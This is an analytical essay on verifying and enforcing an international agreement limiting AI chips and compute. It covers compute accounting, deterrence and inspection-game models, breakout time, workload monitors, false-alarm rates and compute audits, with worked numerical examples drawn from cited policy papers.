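# How the enforcement of an international agreement on AI chips shapes its verification

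## Enforcement and verification in an agreement on AI chips

In an international agreement on AI chips, states limit the development of artificial intelligence by restricting what they do with the specialized processors that train and run it. The computing power of these processors is usually called compute. Any such agreement depends on verification, which is any process the parties use to assess whether the others comply, and on enforcement, which is anything that prevents a violation or leaves the violator worse off.

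How an agreement on AI chips deals with cheating affects what its inspectors have to look for, so its designers can't settle detection first and enforcement afterward. If the parties plan to punish violations with sanctions, someone has to discover a violation in time and persuade other governments that it happened. If the chips are built not to run without a permit, nobody has to catch the forbidden computation, but somebody has to check that this restriction works, and whoever issues the permits gains power over whoever needs them.

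As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits compute. The United States and China ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). They did agree on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and planned a November dialogue that would also cover testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities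 rent in data centers abroad (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The United States therefore already uses chip controls as a policy instrument against China, but the two countries have no joint controls.

Elsewhere there are voluntary accords and appeals. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the accord leading AI executives signed at President Trump's invitation in September relies mostly on the companies to regulate themselves, and that in November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year. A day later, he told the Security Council that states need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither the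 accord nor Guterres's appeals limit anyone's compute.

### Why the limits fall on chips

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy them in seconds and carry them away on a drive. Chips, which provide the compute, are physical and countable, and few firms make them. For these reasons, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers them perhaps the highest-leverage factor in a system for governing AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The brief also describes compute as excludable, which matters for enforcement because a state can withhold chips in a way it cannot withhold ideas. This also makes chips contested, since some countries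 already control their export.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking both AI chips and the data centers that house them, but relying more on the chips. Large data centers are easier to see than chips, but advances in distributed training allow many separate data centers to work as one, so a violator can avoid building a conspicuous facility. Inspectors may struggle to find a covert site at all, whereas the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor.

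The weakness of the approach is that it limits compute rather than the capabilities people fear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and Thiergart's work, describes training compute in its *Summary* of that work as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, names two ways the proxy can fail. Better algorithms may let a state produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent while staying within the limit. Reasoning models can also gain abilities from extra computation when they are used, without a new training run. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run requires chips, power and coordination and so leaves evidence before the model is finished. That seems right, but if algorithms improve, the parties have to lower the limit to keep its effect, and violations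 then need fewer chips or less time, which makes them harder to notice.

### An example agreement

Some numbers help. Suppose that two states each declare a stock of one million H100-equivalents, an H100-equivalent being the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and that both promise to carry out no training run above 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of them measures the size of a run. Suppose also that each chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is well below its rated peak because chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data. With N chips, the forbidden run then takes

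t = 10^26 / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

| Chips used | Share of one state's declared stock | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | about 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 10% | about 29 days |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 290 days |

Each row represents the same amount of work, roughly 69 million chip-hours. A state with a million chips has about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so one forbidden run uses about 0.8% of its yearly supply.

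The figures are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates of any country's stock. The table assumes that a state loses nothing by splitting a run across several data centers. Harack and colleagues make the slightly milder assumption that the losses are minimal, so that their proposals will hold up if distributed training works well. Any losses would lengthen the times in the table, while better chips or better use of them would shorten those times.

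The example is a flat ban, which is simpler and stricter than the case Daley analyzes, in which the United States and China may exceed a compute threshold as long as they declare the run in advance and submit to monitoring. Under a flat ban, the parties have less to dispute, but they also give up more, and a state that expects to gain from a large run has more reason to break the agreement.

### Provers, Verifiers and declarations

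In the literature on verification, the Prover is a state that claims to be showing its compliance, and the Verifier is the state or international body that assesses the claim. In the example agreement, each state plays both roles. Harack and colleagues design for a Prover that wants to demonstrate compliance but also looks for ways around the rules, and will cheat if it can get away with it.

A Verifier can sometimes check compliance without the Prover's help. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspection provisions because everyone thought it infeasible to build a fleet in secret. Satellites and spies can reveal that a data center exists and roughly how much power it draws, but they cannot reliably reveal what its chips are computing from day to day, which is what a limit on training runs restricts. Verifying such a limit therefore requires the Prover's cooperation,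 which normally starts with declarations of its chips, sites and activities. These declarations are useful because they are specific enough for an inspector to go to a listed building and count the chips.

An inspector cannot as easily confirm that nothing is missing from the list. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as it can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by setting one off. It has no comparable way to prove that it lacks a capability, a team or a warehouse full of chips. The example agreement consists almost entirely of such negative claims: that no run above 10^26 FLOP took place on the declared chips, and that there are no other chips.

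For declared chips there is a partial solution, because their number is finite. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the Verifier tests the registry, for instance by re-running some of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust. The Prover then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to fit into them. This reasoning is sound, but the accounting must be nearly complete. In the example agreement, a Prover could account for 99% of its chip-hours over a year, which would be impressive in most audits, and the missing 1% would still be enough for one forbidden run. Compute accounting also doesn't cover chips that the Prover never declared. To find those, the Verifier depends on intelligence work, supply chain records and the fact that secret production takes money and skilled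 people.

### Why neither verification nor enforcement is enough alone

According to Harack and colleagues, verification has three purposes. The first is to detect violations, which must happen before enforcement can begin. The second is to deter violations, since a state that expects to be caught may not attempt one. The third is to let a compliant state show its compliance openly and continuously, so that its rival has less reason to suspect a violation and act on that suspicion.

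How much verification states require depends on how much they fear a covert violation. They did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought a covert violation was unlikely to threaten them seriously. States will probably demand strong verification for AI, given how much the leading ones expect from it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal from If Anyone Builds It that no state has adopted, ties the whole treaty's stability to the parties' ability to verify compliance.

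Detection alone does not stop states from breaking the limit, though, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why. In each round, a state either keeps the limit or breaks it. Let R be what a state gets per round while both keep the limit, and T, the temptation, what it gets by breaking the limit while the other keeps it. If both break it, each gets less than R, but more than a state gets by keeping the limit while the other breaks it. In a single round, a state does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, so both break it, although both would have preferred that both keep it.

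Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another round, that the other side detects an ongoing violation with probability d in each round, and that after detection the violator gets X per round from then on. Comparing the total a state can expect from permanent restraint with the total it can expect from cheating gives the condition for restraint to pay:

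δ × d × (R − X) ≥ (1 − δ) × (T − R).

The right-hand side reflects the immediate gain from cheating, and the left-hand side reflects the expected later loss. If nobody can detect a violation, d is zero and the condition fails. If the other side detects the violation but does nothing, the violator keeps collecting T, so X equals T, the left-hand side turns negative, and the condition fails regardless of how reliable detection is. An agreement therefore needs both detection and a response that lowers the violator's payoff. With T = 5, R = 3, X = 1 and a 90% chance of another round, an 11% chance of detection per round is enough. If the chance of another round drops to 60%, the required chance of detection rises to about 67%.

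Harack and colleagues make the same argument in words and add that even fairly impatient states can sustain cooperation if they can detect and respond to violations quickly. This speed has the same effect as shortening the rounds, which pushes the discount factor δ toward one.

The model assumes that a violator can still be punished effectively in a later round, which may be false for AI. Daley takes seriously the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. If so, sanctions might not work against a state that had completed one forbidden training run, and the threat of later punishment would not deter it. Nobody knows whether this is true, but a designer who thinks it fairly likely has a strong reason to prefer enforcement that acts before the run is complete.

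### The transparency-security tradeoff

Information about a state's chips can prove its compliance, but it can also make the state easier to attack or copy. This transparency-security tradeoff has wrecked agreements before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley recalls that neither figure came from a technical expert. Inspections could help tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy, so each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed UN inspectors partly out of concern that they would learn things about its security apparatus that foreign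 powers could use to attack it.

Even the location of AI chips can be sensitive. An inspector would want to find every chip at its declared address, but a military that regards those chips as part of its strength will not want a rival to have the list of addresses. Checking what the chips do would reveal more. To decide whether a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. In Daley's account, the answers would also reveal how fast the state can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites serve national security and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

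According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff between proving compliance and protecting secrets depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the method reveals beyond compliance, and how much the other side has already learned on its own. A method that revealed only "compliant" or "not compliant" might involve no tradeoff. They think states can reach workable compromises for most of the agreements studied, given serious preparation. Daley is less hopeful. A state that fears leaks restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Daley considers it conjecture that any monitoring system can separate proof of compliance from secrets against a hostile state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's assessment of confidential computing partly supports this caution. This feature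 of existing chips lets two parties run agreed code on private data without seeing each other's inputs, but the Board judges that it would probably not be secure against every state.

None of this fixes how much a Prover must reveal, however. That depends partly on what the Verifier intends to do with the information.

### How the choice of enforcement changes what has to be checked

Most enforcement is outside the scope of Harack and colleagues' report. But in a short passage headed "Enforcement shapes verification", they observe that some enforcement is built into the systems they propose, and that choices about enforcement can significantly change the problem of verification.

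Verification measures can also serve as enforcement in three ways. First, some hardware is restrictive by design. A chip might need a license, a signed digital permission that expires, before it runs at full capacity, so both checking and enforcement happen before the computation. Second, some hardware can disable itself if anyone removes it from its expected setting. Third, placing equipment abroad is itself a kind of enforcement, because a state that leaves the agreement may seize equipment on its own territory but will find it much harder to seize equipment elsewhere.

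States can also respond from outside once they believe that a violation has occurred. They can protest, withdraw from the agreement, impose sanctions or, at the extreme, use force. In the repeated game, an outside response lowers X, the violator's payoff after discovery. It therefore needs a good chance of discovery, so the Verifier has to learn what the Prover's chips have been computing. Built-in enforcement mostly affects T, by making the violation impossible, slower or less rewarding, whether or not anyone notices the attempt.

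Built-in enforcement still requires verification, but it gives the Verifier different things to check. Under a licensing system, the Verifier needs to know whether every chip truly stops without a license and whether the licensed work matches the application, as well as what the chips did in the past. If equipment is designed to disable itself, the Verifier has to check the sensors and seals. If the equipment is abroad, the Verifier has to check who really controls the building. In some of these cases, the Prover may be able to disclose much less about its workloads, which eases the tradeoff between transparency and security, but it has to accept machinery that a rival could conceivably turn against it.

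Built-in enforcement would also take several years to put in place, because new mechanisms on the chips would have to be designed, manufactured and spread through the existing stock. Harack and colleagues see no feasible way to verify the entire structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what hardware-based verification between states would require. The most optimistic was that it could be ready for production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it is impossible. An agreement signed soon would probably have to rely on outside responses at first, even if its parties intended to replace them with built-in enforcement.

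Even the best hardware would not remove the need for political decisions. Harack and colleagues explicitly do not claim that built-in enforcement would be enough to make an agreement credible. A licensed chip does not stop a government from building unlicensed ones, or from breaking into the chips it has and accepting the consequences. The other party must then choose again among protest, sanctions and force, and that choice is useful only if it comes early enough. A system that discovers a run after the state has trained and copied the model provides, as Daley puts it, information and not a warning. In the example agreement, a state that uses all its declared chips finishes training in 2.9 days.

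## How fast and how certain detection must be for a given response

If the hardware in the example agreement only reports, the chips will run anything, including a forbidden training run, and the only deterrent is what other states would do once they learned of it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment for this kind of agreement. Network taps intercept the data passing between the Prover's machines and feed it to a checking environment, which recomputes some of the work and issues a disclosure in a format both sides have agreed on. The Verifier relies on this environment for an accurate disclosure, and the Prover relies on it to reveal nothing more. None of the equipment can stop a computation, so how reliable the reports must be depends on what happens to a state after an unfavorable report.

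### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects, and let L be what it loses if the others detect the violation and punish it. Complying counts as zero. If p is the probability of detection, the violation is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is negative, so that the state does better to comply, when

p > G / (G + L).

A penalty worth a quarter of the gain from a violation deters only if the probability of detection is above 80%. The probability must be above 50% if the penalty equals the gain, and above 20% if the penalty is four times the gain. Severe penalties can therefore make up for poor inspections, provided the parties are willing to impose them. If they can agree only on weak penalties, they need excellent inspectors.

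The formula assumes that the state decides once, knows p, and judges a gamble by its average result. L is a net figure, so it shrinks by the value of any gains the violator keeps. A violator that had already trained and copied a model would probably keep some of them.

The calculation also assumes that punishment follows every detection and that compliant states are never punished. If punishment follows only a fraction r of detections, p × r has to exceed G/(G + L). If instead a compliant state suffers the penalty with probability f, it loses f × L on average, and p has to exceed (G + f × L)/(G + L).

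| Loss after detection | Detection needed if punishment is certain | If punishment follows 75% of detections | If a compliant state has a 5% risk of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| G/4 | 80% | impossible | 81% |
| G | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 4G | 20% | 27% | 24% |

With the mild penalty, no detector is good enough once the other states fail to respond to a quarter of the violations they discover. The last column understates the harm from false accusations. When L is 4G and f is 5%, a compliant state expects to lose a fifth of G each time the Verifier runs its check, so it may prefer to have no agreement.

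G is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A government that sees a forbidden model as a modest commercial advantage might estimate that G is about equal to L. One that expects the model to give it a decisive lead might put G at 20 times the largest loss the others could inflict, which would require a probability of detection above 95%. The Verifier has to base its standard for detection on the Prover's estimate of G, which it can only guess.

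### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied problems of this kind as inspection games since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher of RAND modeled an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are occasions to cheat. In the simplest version, each inspection costs the Verifier c and always reveals a violation, and a violation that escapes inspection does the Verifier harm H. No fixed plan is stable, because the Prover complies if the Verifier always inspects, which makes the inspections a waste of money, and cheats if the Verifier stops. In equilibrium, both choose at random. The Verifier inspects with probability G/(G + L), where G is the Prover's gain from undetected cheating and L is its loss if caught, so the Prover does equally well by complying or cheating. The Prover cheats with probability c/H, which leaves the Verifier indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

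The Prover's rate of cheating, c/H, doesn't depend on the penalty L. Doubling L lets the Verifier inspect less often, so heavier sanctions alone don't reduce cheating. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the Prover does best to comply every time if the Verifier announces an inspection rate slightly above G/(G + L) in advance and cannot go back on it. The parties should therefore write the inspection rate into the agreement or automate it, rather than leave it to whoever controls the inspectors' budget and might cut inspections in a quiet year.

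### Detection in time

So far, p has meant the chance of detection at any time, which is the wrong quantity if the response is meant to stop the run. Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments: when a rule applies to a computation, when the Prover commits to a claim about what it ran, when the Verifier checks the claim, and when enforcement happens. Under a reporting-only agreement, enforcement comes after the computation has begun, and possibly after it has ended.

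A long gap between the commitment and the check does not have to weaken the evidence. A Prover could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that fixes the log's contents without revealing them. The Verifier could then examine the log months later, knowing that the Prover had not rewritten it in the meantime. That may be enough if the parties only want to punish. If they want to interrupt the violation, they need

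detection delay + response delay < duration of the violation,

with the detection delay counted from the start of the violation. The following table applies this to the example agreement. It gives the time left for a response if the run begins just after an inspection or report, and if the next check recognizes the violation at once.

| Chips used | Duration of the run | Inspection every 30 days | Report every 14 days | Daily report |
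|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | none | none | 1.9 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | none | 15 days | 28 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 260 days | 276 days | 289 days |

Monthly inspection is adequate against a training run that uses 1% of a state's declared chips but useless against one that uses all of them. Inspectors with the same skill and access could therefore give an agreement strong protection or none, depending on how many chips a state can use for training at once.

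Surprise inspections help somewhat. If the inspector comes once in every 30 days at a moment the Prover cannot predict, the visit has about a 10% chance of falling within a 2.9-day run. By the deterrence condition, the penalty would then have to be more than nine times the gain. Even a visit during the run might come on its last afternoon. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively when a data center first enters the system and later to return for random checks, for challenge inspections that the Verifier demands, and when the Prover wants to replace equipment. Such visits are a good way to confirm that nobody has tampered with the monitoring devices, but catching a fast run requires nearly continuous monitoring.

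Automatic monitors can detect prohibited work within seconds. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a laboratory test of a monitor that compares the electric current flowing into a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, with a reference recording of the declared work. The monitor detected prohibited training with a median delay of 3.0 seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It requires a clean reference recording.

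A rate estimated from one alarm is unreliable, but it shows how the problem grows with scale. If each of one million chips had such a monitor and produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the Verifier would receive about 114,000 false alarms an hour, too many to investigate one by one. It could still watch the total, since a forbidden run needs thousands of chips at the same time. False alarms would average about 1,900 a minute, so a run that set off the monitors on 10,000 chips within the same minute would stand out clearly. This works less well if false alarms come in bunches, and some probably would, because a software update can change the behavior of many chips at once.

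Faster detection also weakens security. According to Harack and colleagues, information has to flow fairly continuously for verification to be highly credible, and each flow gives an attacker another way in. Replacing monthly visits with a permanent data link shortens the detection delay but worsens the transparency-security tradeoff.

If the parties accept that and detection takes seconds, governments still have only 2.9 days to confirm the alarm, consult each other, decide, and make the Prover stop. Sanctions don't work in three days, and few governments would use force after only three days' thought. Better sensors cannot solve this problem, because the response takes up nearly all the available time.

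### Breakout time

The alternative is to make the violation slower. In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to break its commitments, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from an estimated two or three months to at least a year. Inspections alone could not have done that, so the agreement limited the number of centrifuges Iran could operate and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep. With these limits, other governments would have months to react if inspectors found a violation.

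The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, uses a similar calculation to decide how often to inspect. Its timeliness goals for detecting missing material are shorter when the material is closer to use in a weapon: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that is ready for processing, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and one year for materials such as low-enriched uranium that need further enrichment or irradiation. But the Agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, so even the one-month goal could be too slow in the worst case.

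Applied to chips, the calculation runs backward from the delays to the number of chips. Say that detection takes up to 30 days and an effective response another 60. A forbidden run must then last at least 90 days, and that is only the case if the state can divert no more than

10^26 / (90 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 32,000 chips,

or 3.2% of its declared stock. For a breakout time of one year, as in the Iranian case, the figure is about 7,900 chips, less than 1% of the stock. The parties could come nearer to these numbers by reducing their stocks, or by arranging their data centers so that it takes a long and visible effort to move chips from permitted work to training. Both are costly. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, who writes as a non-expert, judges that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying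 on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking workloads aren't ready. In terms of breakout time that is a sensible if drastic solution, since a state would have to switch the buildings on again before it could start.

Stockpiles of partly enriched uranium shorten breakout time, and partly trained models can do the same. Enriching uranium to 20% takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a state with plenty of 20% material can break out quickly. A state in the example agreement may lawfully train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it continues the training on its whole stock of chips, it reaches 10^26 FLOP in about seven more hours, instead of the 2.9 days it would need from scratch.

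A model just above the training limit is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. This suggests that the designer should measure breakout time from the most advanced position a state may lawfully hold to the level of capability the parties fear. If they fear models trained with 10^27 FLOP and set the limit at 10^26, a state that starts from the limit would need about 26 days to reach 10^27 using its whole stock of chips. Better algorithms would use up some of that tenfold margin every year.

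### When the only punishment is that the other side leaves too

The analysis so far has taken the penalty L as given. In many agreements, the only reliable punishment for a violation is that the other party will abandon the limits too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyzes this case as a game in its appendix. The report is about chips with an added processor that can make verifiable claims about the chip's behavior, but the game would apply to any two powers that can detect each other's violations.

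Each power either keeps the agreement or covertly defects from it, and once one of them discovers a defection, both race without restraint. Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so U(W) = 2 means that a state values dominance twice as highly as the agreement. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for instance through a war between them or the loss of control over AI systems. P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race given that it was the first to defect. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does catastrophe. Cooperation is stable if

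U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The left-hand side is what a defector can expect, and the right-hand side is what it already has.

The speed of detection affects P(W|D), the first defector's chance of winning the race. If the other side notices the defection immediately, both sides start racing at almost the same time, and this chance is close to 0.5. The longer the defection stays secret, the larger the defector's lead and the higher its chance of winning.

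For their main example Aarne and Petrie take U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. Then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and cooperation holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. A state would have to give itself odds of almost three to one before defection looked rational, and they think it plausible that a good verification system would detect defection too quickly for that. With U(W) = 2 the threshold falls to 0.56, which is barely above the chance a defector has when the other side notices at once. Other values of the threshold follow from the same formula:

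| | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.1 | P(doom) = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(W) = 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | just under 1 |
| U(W) = 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| U(W) = 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | just under 0.5 |

In the bottom row every threshold is below 0.5, so even instant detection doesn't make the agreement stable. With P(doom) at 0.1, this happens when U(W) exceeds about 2.2. Above that value, paying for faster monitors doesn't help. The parties need a punishment that goes beyond leaving the agreement, or hardware that prevents the violation.

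Aarne and Petrie estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state mostly content with what it has. Their figure of 1.5 is a compromise between the two. It seems reasonable, but the whole result depends on it, and it is a judgment about governments' ambitions that no inspection could confirm.

Within the range that people usually discuss, P(doom) affects the threshold less than U(W) does. Aarne and Petrie base their value of 0.1 on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They adjust the figure upward because the researchers' estimates allowed for international coordination, whereas P(doom) in the model is the risk without it. Stability, though, depends on how high the government tempted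 to defect believes the risk is. If its leaders put the risk at 1%, the threshold for U(W) = 1.5 drops from 0.74 to 0.67, a smaller change than raising U(W) from 1.5 to 2 produces.

The appendix also contains a slip that a designer should correct before using it. Aarne and Petrie write that cooperation is stable at any value of P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). Since P(W|D) can be as high as 1, the stability condition actually requires U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which gives

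P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

The two expressions agree when U(W) is 2. At 1.5 the printed version is too strict, requiring a P(doom) above 0.67 where 0.33 is enough. When U(W) is larger than 2 the printed version is too lenient, which is the more dangerous error. For U(W) = 4 and P(doom) = 0.3, the agreement would count as stable under the printed condition whatever the defector's chances. Under the stability condition itself, defection is the better choice as soon as P(W|D) exceeds 0.36, which it always does. The thresholds of 0.74 and 0.56 don't depend on the misprinted line.

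The same inequality also applies to whether a state would join the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, given plausible values, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race might find it worthwhile to sign. With the values in their main example it would not, because 1.35 × 0.8 is 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. The leader would sign if it put P(doom) above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader by more than 8%. Aarne and Petrie mention such concessions as a possibility, and with these values small ones would be enough.

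Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the model's simplifications. It gives defeat the same value as catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than it would to a government that would much rather lose to a human rival than perish. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also treats defection as all or nothing and assumes that any detected defection ends the agreement. Real states would have to deal with incidents such as a refused inspection or a suspicious research project, and they might repair the agreement after a small breach if the offender temporarily accepted more intrusive inspection. The model also implies that a high enough P(doom) rules out defection whatever the odds. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state sure of winning could give up some of its lead to proceed more safely.

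A more practical difficulty is that the model doesn't connect P(W|D) to the length of a lead in days. A designer can work out that a run on all the declared chips takes 2.9 days, and that daily reports would reveal it after one. But nobody knows whether a lead of one day, or of one finished model, raises the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.51 or to 0.90. Under a reporting-only agreement, the other side's chips are unrestricted, so it can at least respond by turning them to the forbidden work the same day. This keeps P(W|D) down. Aarne and Petrie point out that it also means the collapse of such an agreement could set off an extremely rapid and dangerous race.

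To add an outside penalty to the model, let s be the harm sanctions do to the defector, in the same units as the value of the agreement. Cooperation is stable if the defector's expected gain minus s is less than 1. For U(W) = 2.5, P(doom) = 0.1 and P(W|D) = 0.6, the expected gain is 1.35, so s must exceed 0.35, about a third of what the agreement is worth to the state. The weak point is the assumption that the defector suffers the sanctions whether it wins or loses. If a winner can ignore them, they reduce the expected gain by much less than s.

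### How certain is certain enough

An alarm can be fast and still be wrong. Suppose governments think there is a 5% chance that their rival is carrying out a forbidden run in a given period. The monitoring system detects 80% of such runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the periods without one. When it raises an alarm, the probability that there really is a violation is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%.

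A system that easily satisfies the deterrence condition for moderate penalties thus produces more false alarms than correct ones. If a second, independent system of the same quality confirms the alarm, the probability that the violation is real rises to 93%. But the chance that both systems detect a real violation is only 64%, and a second check that takes two days uses up two-thirds of the run on the full stock. Waiting for confirmation makes an alarm more reliable but delays the response, and the duration of the violation limits how long states can wait.

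*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are security features built into the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power consumption. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and together they provide redundancy.

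Redundancy can help even if each layer is poor. Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the parties act when any layer raises an alarm, they detect 88% of violations but also accuse an innocent state 26% of the time. If they wait until at least two layers raise an alarm, they detect 58% of violations and accuse an innocent state about 3% of the time. A 58% chance of detection satisfies the deterrence condition if the penalty equals the gain, while the 30% chance from a single layer falls well short.

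The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they may not. In Baker and colleagues' plan, the network taps and the sensors would both probably need clusters of trusted computers to analyze their data, so someone who compromised those clusters could defeat both layers at once. The technical layers also need considerable research before they can resist a determined state, whereas the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of chips over multiple months. An employee may well report a violation in that time, but it would be optimistic to expect a tip within three days.

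A refusal to cooperate is easier to prove than a forbidden computation. Baker and colleagues note that the parties to an agreement could presume that a state which obstructs verification is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could treat the obstruction itself as a violation. Either rule would shorten the detection delay, because the Verifier would need to show only that the Prover had disconnected a monitor or turned an inspector away, without finding out what the chips were doing.

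Some of the most detailed recent work on the accuracy of compute audits is about companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives a company's auditors the same two tasks as a Verifier, which are to check the compute they can see and to rule out any they can't. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) turn this idea into a procedure. A company logs the chip-hours, chip type, time and user of every workload, as well as the code and datasets for research jobs. AI systems and people then sort the workloads by whether they advance AI capabilities. The company also converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its compute was idle.

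In the basic version of the system that Larsen and Dean propose, the company publishes the result about every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. The disclosure explains the method, lists discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimates the error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. Larsen and Dean judge that this version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown of AI development, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they say that they are not very confident in any given detail.

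Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean consider capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute, compared with 64% in their example of a company without a cap. If the error amounts to 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% might really be using 21%. That would be a serious breach, but the research would still have only about a third of the compute it had before the cap, which is most of the intended reduction.

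A flat ban on even a single training run leaves far less room for error. In the example agreement, 6% of the declared stock is 60,000 chips, which could go undetected within the auditor's margin of error and perform seven forbidden runs in a year. To rule out even one run, the margin would have to be below about 0.8%.

Still, an audit can slow down a violation that it cannot exclude. A state that wants to stay within a 6% margin can use only 60,000 of its million chips for the run, which then takes 48 days instead of 2.9. At least one monthly inspection then falls within the run, and if the inspectors look at the right chips, at least 18 days remain for a response.

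## Who judges a violation, who responds, and what evidence they need

Inspectors who discover a forbidden run with 18 days to spare can't stop it themselves. Someone has to decide whether their evidence is good enough, and someone has to act on that decision. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about this problem in *After Detection – What?* (1961), when most work on disarmament was about catching cheats. He argued that a would-be violator cares about what happens after discovery, and often has reason to expect very little response. The evidence will be open to dispute, and the violator will have an excuse ready. Leaders who staked their reputations on a treaty are slow to announce that it has failed, and a democracy must also persuade its voters to pay for countermeasures. The deterrence condition accounts for this problem with r, the fraction of detections that lead to punishment.

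How good the evidence has to be depends on the response. Let q be the probability that the violation is real, given everything the deciding government knows. Let B be the benefit of responding to a real violation, and C the harm the same response does if the accused state was complying. Responding is better than waiting when

q > C / (B + C).

| Response | Harm if the accusation is wrong | Probability needed |
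|---|---|---|
| Suspending one's own limits for a month | B/4 | 20% |
| Trade sanctions | B | 50% |
| Covert sabotage | 4B | 80% |
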